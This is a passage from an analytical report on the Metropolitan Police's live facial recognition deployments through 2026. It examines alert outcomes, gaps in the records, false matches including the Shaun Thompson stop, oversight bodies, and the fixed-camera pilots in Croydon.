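Deployments in 2026 averaged ten alerts each, the same as the trial deployments with the longest watchlists, although watchlists now hold around 18,000 names. The busiest recent operation was on 30 and 31 August 2026, the weekend of the Notting Hill Carnival. Eight deployments near the route produced 221 alerts, only one of them recorded as false, and 129 arrests. At Kensington Park Road on the second day, an alert came about every 12 minutes for more than eight hours.

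### What happened after an alert

Of the 2,372 alerts up to August 2026, 1,230 (52%) led to an arrest, 263 (11%) to an "other" outcome and 862 (36%) to "no action". The remaining 17 are roughly the false alerts plus a few with no recorded outcome.

The Met counts nearly all "no action" matches as correct, so the label does not necessarily mean that officers ignored or rejected the alert. The watchlists include people under court orders as well as people wanted for arrest. An officer might stop someone under an order, find that they were obeying it and let them go. "No action" could also cover people who had already settled the matter with a court or who disappeared before officers reached them.

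Outcomes varied widely between places. At Tooting on 26 March, 12 of 15 alerts ended in no action. At Uxbridge a month later, 11 of 14 had an "other" outcome, and at Brixton on 17 July officers made 16 arrests from 25 alerts. Different watchlists or different habits among the officers might explain this, but the published figures don't show which.

Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* says that most people flagged in the year covered by the annual report were not wanted for arrest. This is consistent with the 46% of alerts that led to an arrest that year, though wanted people who got away would also be missing from the arrests. So far in 2026, just over half of alerts have led to an arrest. Neither figure shows how many people the police troubled needlessly, because an officer may have had a good reason to check on someone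 under a court order without arresting them.

The Metropolitan Police emphasises who it has caught, reporting in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) that more than a quarter of the 962 arrests were for offences involving violence against women and girls. It also reports that more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,400 people arrested since the programme's count began had been charged or cautioned. The trial researchers could not report such outcomes because they did not follow arrests to court. The figures suggest that most arrests had some basis, although a charge may be for a less serious offence than the one on the watchlist.

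### What the records leave out

The 2026 record doesn't include the number of people stopped or the time of any alert, decision or stop. The entry would be the same whether an officer studied the pictures for a minute before moving or ran after somebody immediately. The researchers at Soho and Romford had to note the order of events themselves to discover that officers were setting off too early.

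The Met's policy requires staff to log how they carry out each deployment. These logs may contain some of the missing times, and the software must register when it issues an alert. Publishing the time of each alert and each stop would reveal very hasty stops, but nobody could tell a quick decision from no decision unless officers also recorded when they reached one.

The columns for true and false alerts, each split into "confirmed" and "unconfirmed", are also hard to interpret. From January to August 2026, the record lists 37 unconfirmed true alerts and no unconfirmed false ones. An unconfirmed true alert is presumably one that officers believed was correct but could not check, perhaps because the person had gone. If so, the Met is counting these matches as correct based on an officer's opinion, as the Welsh researchers did.

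The zero is more puzzling. Officers may not have dismissed a single alert from the pictures alone in eight months, although in the London trials they dismissed 16 of 42 that way. Or they may have recorded such alerts as confirmed false once they had compared the two faces. The zero would be ordinary in the second case, but in the first it would mean that the human check had almost stopped filtering out alerts. The force needs to explain what it means by "confirmed".

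Some entries are clearly mistakes. The row for King's Cross on 16 May 2026 lists three alerts and three arrests but no true or false alerts, and a June deployment is dated March. These errors hardly affect the totals, but they suggest staff type in the figures by hand.

The Metropolitan Police has refused to say how many officers it sends to each deployment, saying that disclosure would harm policing. In reply to another request, it said that its published sheets did not list the type of crime behind each arrest, but that it hoped to add this.

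Even less is known about other forces. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, reports that police nationally scanned 8.6 million faces last year, up from 4.7 million the year before. The Met accounts for at most about half of those scans. Yet Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes the records from South Wales, Suffolk, Northumbria and other forces as patchy, and suggesting perhaps a few dozen arrests. The government keeps no central count, so there is no Welsh equivalent of the table above. The Met had not published an annual report for 2026 by early November.

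### When the software was wrong

The best evidence about officers' judgement comes from the few alerts that police admit were false. Holgate and Farbey say there were 12 between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and that police had no contact with the person flagged in four of them. Officers therefore approached the other eight people.

In the trials, officers went after 18 of the 34 people who might have been wrongly matched, and rejected the other 16. They therefore caught at most 47% of wrong matches in 2018 and 2019, compared with 33% in 2025. The 2025 figure is based on only 12 cases, too few for the difference to mean much. Officers may also have missed some of the four people behind the 33% without judging the match to be wrong.

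Wrong matches should also be harder to spot now, because at a threshold of 0.64 the software no longer shows officers the least convincing pairs. An officer today could be as careful as one at Soho and still reject a smaller share of the wrong matches.

According to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers spoke only briefly to six of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year covered by the annual report and did not stop the other four. The Met says no false alert led to an arrest in that period. These descriptions come from the force and appear without accounts from any of the six people.

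BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black. At least four of the six people officers spoke to must therefore have been black. The Met said that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If a quarter were, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 2,400 times. The result would fall within the usual limits of chance only if about half or more were black.

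Biased software is one possible cause, and the make-up of the watchlists is another. If black people are over-represented on the watchlists, a black passer-by will be compared with more people who look similar, which could lead to more false alerts even if the software is equally accurate for all groups. Either way, the remaining mistakes seem to affect some groups more than others.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

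Thompson's case is the best-documented wrong stop since the trials, partly because he went to court. Live facial recognition matched him to his brother near London Bridge in February 2024. According to Holgate and Farbey, the brother was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for him for breaching bail, after an allegation that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm.

The officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist but continued to question him and asked for his fingerprints. When he declined, they threatened to arrest him. He showed them a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, and they ended the stop after checking his brother's record on the Police National Computer.

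The judges do not say in which order the officers threatened him and saw the passport. Two journalists give more detail. Computer Weekly reports that officers held Thompson for almost 30 minutes and repeatedly demanded his fingerprints even though he had shown them several identity documents. Wilding says they questioned him for more than 20 minutes. (Computer Weekly dates the stop to February 2025, a year later than the court does.)

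How we should judge the officers depends heavily on whether they threatened Thompson before or after seeing his documents. If the threat came after, they trusted a match they already doubted over proof of his identity. If it came before, he had not yet shown who he was, though he had no general duty to do so. Computer Weekly's account supports the view that the threat came after, but no court has tested it.

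The visual check worked better in Thompson's stop than it often did in the trials. The officers noticed that something was wrong, even though brothers can look very alike, but they continued the stop and left Thompson to resolve their doubt. Similarly, officers in the vans in 2018 and 2019 usually intervened when they disagreed about a match. A higher threshold makes a stop like Thompson's less likely, but it does not change what officers do when they are in doubt.

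The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) records that Thompson felt distressed and angry, and feared that the software would wrongly identify him again. Because he had settled his claim about the stop, the judges did not rule on his treatment. Page argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) that the narrow framing of the case left significant questions unanswered.

Silkie Carlo, who saw Thompson's stop, also told the court that an officer at a London Bridge deployment in February 2024 tried to stop somebody whose face was covered. By her account, when she asked him why, he accepted that people may legally cover their faces, but said it was "suspicious activity" that entitled him to stop and question the person.

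The judges refused to admit this statement because it concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful. They did not find it untrue. Computer Weekly had seen similar stops at Romford five years earlier, so at least some officers seem to have kept treating avoidance of the cameras as a reason for suspicion. But nobody stopped Wilding when he pulled his T-shirt over his face as he passed a van in late 2025.

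### Mistakes made with more time

Wilding describes two wrongful arrests that began with retrospective facial recognition, in which staff search a database for a face from an existing image. Unlike officers responding to a live alert, staff running these searches don't have to decide before the person walks out of sight.

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. He spent ten hours in a cell before officers interviewed him. He says that when he asked whether the man in the picture looked like him, the officers laughed at how different the two men looked. Thames Valley Police accepted that bias in the software might have contributed to the arrest but denied racial profiling, saying officers had assessed the images themselves before the arrest.

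In the other case, South Wales Police paid damages to a black man whom officers arrested after he appeared 32nd in a list of possible matches. Someone must have passed over 31 higher-ranked suggestions rather than simply accepting the computer's first choice.

Both cases suggest an officer's approval is a weak safeguard even when there is plenty of time, though lawyers and journalists hear about the failures and not the searches that staff correctly dismissed. The cases also show that giving officers in the street more time would not be enough unless they used it to look for reasons why a match might be wrong.

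### Who has watched officers since the trials

No published field study covering the years since 2020 seems comparable to the Cardiff and Essex research. Several people and organisations have examined the technology less directly.

Carlo has attended what she calls "countless" deployments since 2017. She can see stops that no official record describes, but from the street she cannot see how officers decided to make them. Holgate and Farbey treated her as an advocate rather than an independent expert, but had no reason to doubt that she knew a great deal about how deployments worked.

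Wilding visited a deployment at Hammersmith on a Tuesday afternoon in March 2026 with the London Assembly member Zoë Garbett. He saw about ten uniformed officers around a van and heard Garbett question two police representatives, but he does not describe any stop. The Met's record lists only one Hammersmith deployment that month, on Tuesday 3 March, which produced 13 alerts, seven arrests and one of the year's 13 false alerts in under four hours. Wilding may have arrived at a quiet time, but even a reporter standing beside the van could not easily see how officers responded to alerts.

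Official bodies have mostly studied the software and police records. The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 evaluation used footage from real deployments in a test setting, so it measured the algorithm and not the officers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had a statistician analyse the Met's data from 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, which covered 1.7 million people. These counts cannot show how officers reached their decisions. Essex Police produced an equality assessment of its own deployments, but Computer Weekly reported that it was inconsistent and used poor methods.

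The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, audited the Met and found that the force did not refresh its live facial recognition training or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The auditors still rated the force's data protection arrangements "reasonable" overall. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, has suggested that forces do not collect the data needed to judge how well facial recognition works as an investigative tool.

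The training gap matters because officers now see few false alerts. In 2018 an officer could learn to be cautious from an afternoon of false alerts at Stratford, but an officer in 2026 may work for months without seeing one and needs refresher training to remember what they look like.

Wilding notes that all five permanent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioners have asked for stronger rules on facial recognition, but he does not mention any of them observing how officers handle alerts.

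### Do officers check less when errors are rare?

The police have a strong case that they now make fewer errors. In 2018 and 2019, officers stopped 14 wrongly matched people at six London deployments. In more than nine months of 2025, they approached eight, out of millions who passed the cameras. Anya Proops, the Met's barrister, told the High Court that misidentification was "a vanishingly small problem", which is a fair description of the risk to any one passer-by.

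Critics reply that the average risk is a poor guide to what happens to someone in Thompson's position. When mistakes are rarer, an officer has less reason to believe a person who claims to have been misidentified. If alerts primed officers to engage when most alerts were wrong, as Fussey, Murray and Stevens argued, the effect should be at least as strong now that nearly all are right.

No study has tested whether officers have become less careful, and the force's low error rate is not proof that they are checking the matches. In 2026, an officer who stopped everyone the software flagged, without looking at the pictures, would have been right about 99.5% of the time.

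Officers also gain little from checking alerts. Suppose, as an invented example, that an officer spots a third of the wrong matches but also mistakenly rejects two in every 100 correct ones. Among 2,372 alerts, 13 of them wrong, this officer would reject about four strangers and 47 people who really were on the watchlist, so about 11 in 12 rejections would be mistakes. An officer who noticed this would sensibly reject fewer alerts, and would then miss more of the wrong ones.

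There is a little evidence that officers adjust in this way. In Cardiff, the operator whose van produced only false alerts became less willing to trust later alerts. A long run of correct alerts ought to have the opposite effect. The Met's policy rules out automatic stops, but it sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person after adjudication.

Other evidence suggests that officers still do some checking. They did not approach four of the 12 people wrongly flagged in 2025, and those who stopped Thompson had noticed that he might be the wrong man. Because fewer than ten in every 1,000 alerts are false, officers may also have more time to look carefully than the Welsh operators who had to deal with hundreds of bad matches a day.

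Officers probably trust an alert more now, and they are probably right to. The danger is in how they treat the occasional person who says the alert is wrong. The Met could measure this by occasionally sending officers a deliberately false match and recording whether they reject it before stopping anyone.

The force has made one comparison between facial recognition and ordinary police work. Lindsey Chiswick of the Met told the court that, based on officers' hours, an arrest by traditional methods cost 53.9% more than one using facial recognition. Wilding learned that the calculation left out the cost of the technology and the seriousness of the offences. It also cannot show whether officers using photographs and local knowledge stop fewer people by mistake.

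### Cameras without a van

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Met ran its first pilot of fixed cameras, in Croydon. A deployment normally needs a van to carry the cameras and computers, but the pilot did not use one, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Staff monitor the system remotely while officers on the ground identify the people it matches, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

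The Met's permanent live facial recognition cameras scanned 470,000 faces during their pilot and produced one false alert and no wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. SC Media reports 173 arrests.

Staff at a remote screen cannot see the person directly, so the officer on the street must make more of the judgement. If they disagree, they have to settle it by radio or message while the person moves away.

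Biometric Update's *Bedroq wins £263K contract for Met Police fixed facial recognition cameras* gives the supplier's view that vans were expensive to staff and hard to use on a larger scale. Bedroq, which installed the Croydon system, says in its own case study that the network sends alerts to officers with little delay, which would help with the lag that frustrated operators in Cardiff. The system's 15 cameras give the software at least 80 pixels between a person's eyes, the setting that South Wales Police abandoned after one day in 2017.

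The deployment record does not distinguish fixed cameras from vans, but the fixed-camera pilot took place in North End, Croydon's main shopping street, and the Met said it would keep using the cameras there. From January to August 2026, the 25 North End deployments produced 337 alerts and 188 arrests. Arrests followed 56% of alerts there and 51% elsewhere, a small difference that could be due to chance or to the watchlists. Fixed cameras seem to have been about as effective as vans for making arrests.

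Alerts came about every 16 minutes at North End, roughly twice as often as at other sites. An arrest takes officers off the street, so frequent alerts could leave too few to deal with the next one, as happened to intervention teams in Cardiff. The Met does not publish how many officers it sends, so it is impossible to tell whether they kept up because they worked quickly or because there were many of them.

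Between February and July 2026, British Transport Police ran 18 deployments at London railway stations and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system produced one alert, which was false. The trial took nearly 100 hours of police time and cost more than £320,000. Biometric Update's account of the trial does not state whether officers stopped the person. It would be useful to know, because at the second Stratford deployment, officers who were bored after a similar wait accepted the only alert of the day, which proved wrong.

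The Met's test of operator-initiated facial recognition, which searches custody records, involves 100 officers. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* says officers must first try other reasonable ways to identify someone. They may then use the tool only on a person they suspect of an offence who seems to have withheld or falsified their details, or after an arrest or detention. On the first day, officers used it to identify an intoxicated woman who had been walking into traffic and could not say who she was. The search helped them get her medical care, but the article does not say whether they had detained her, so it is unclear which condition they relied on.
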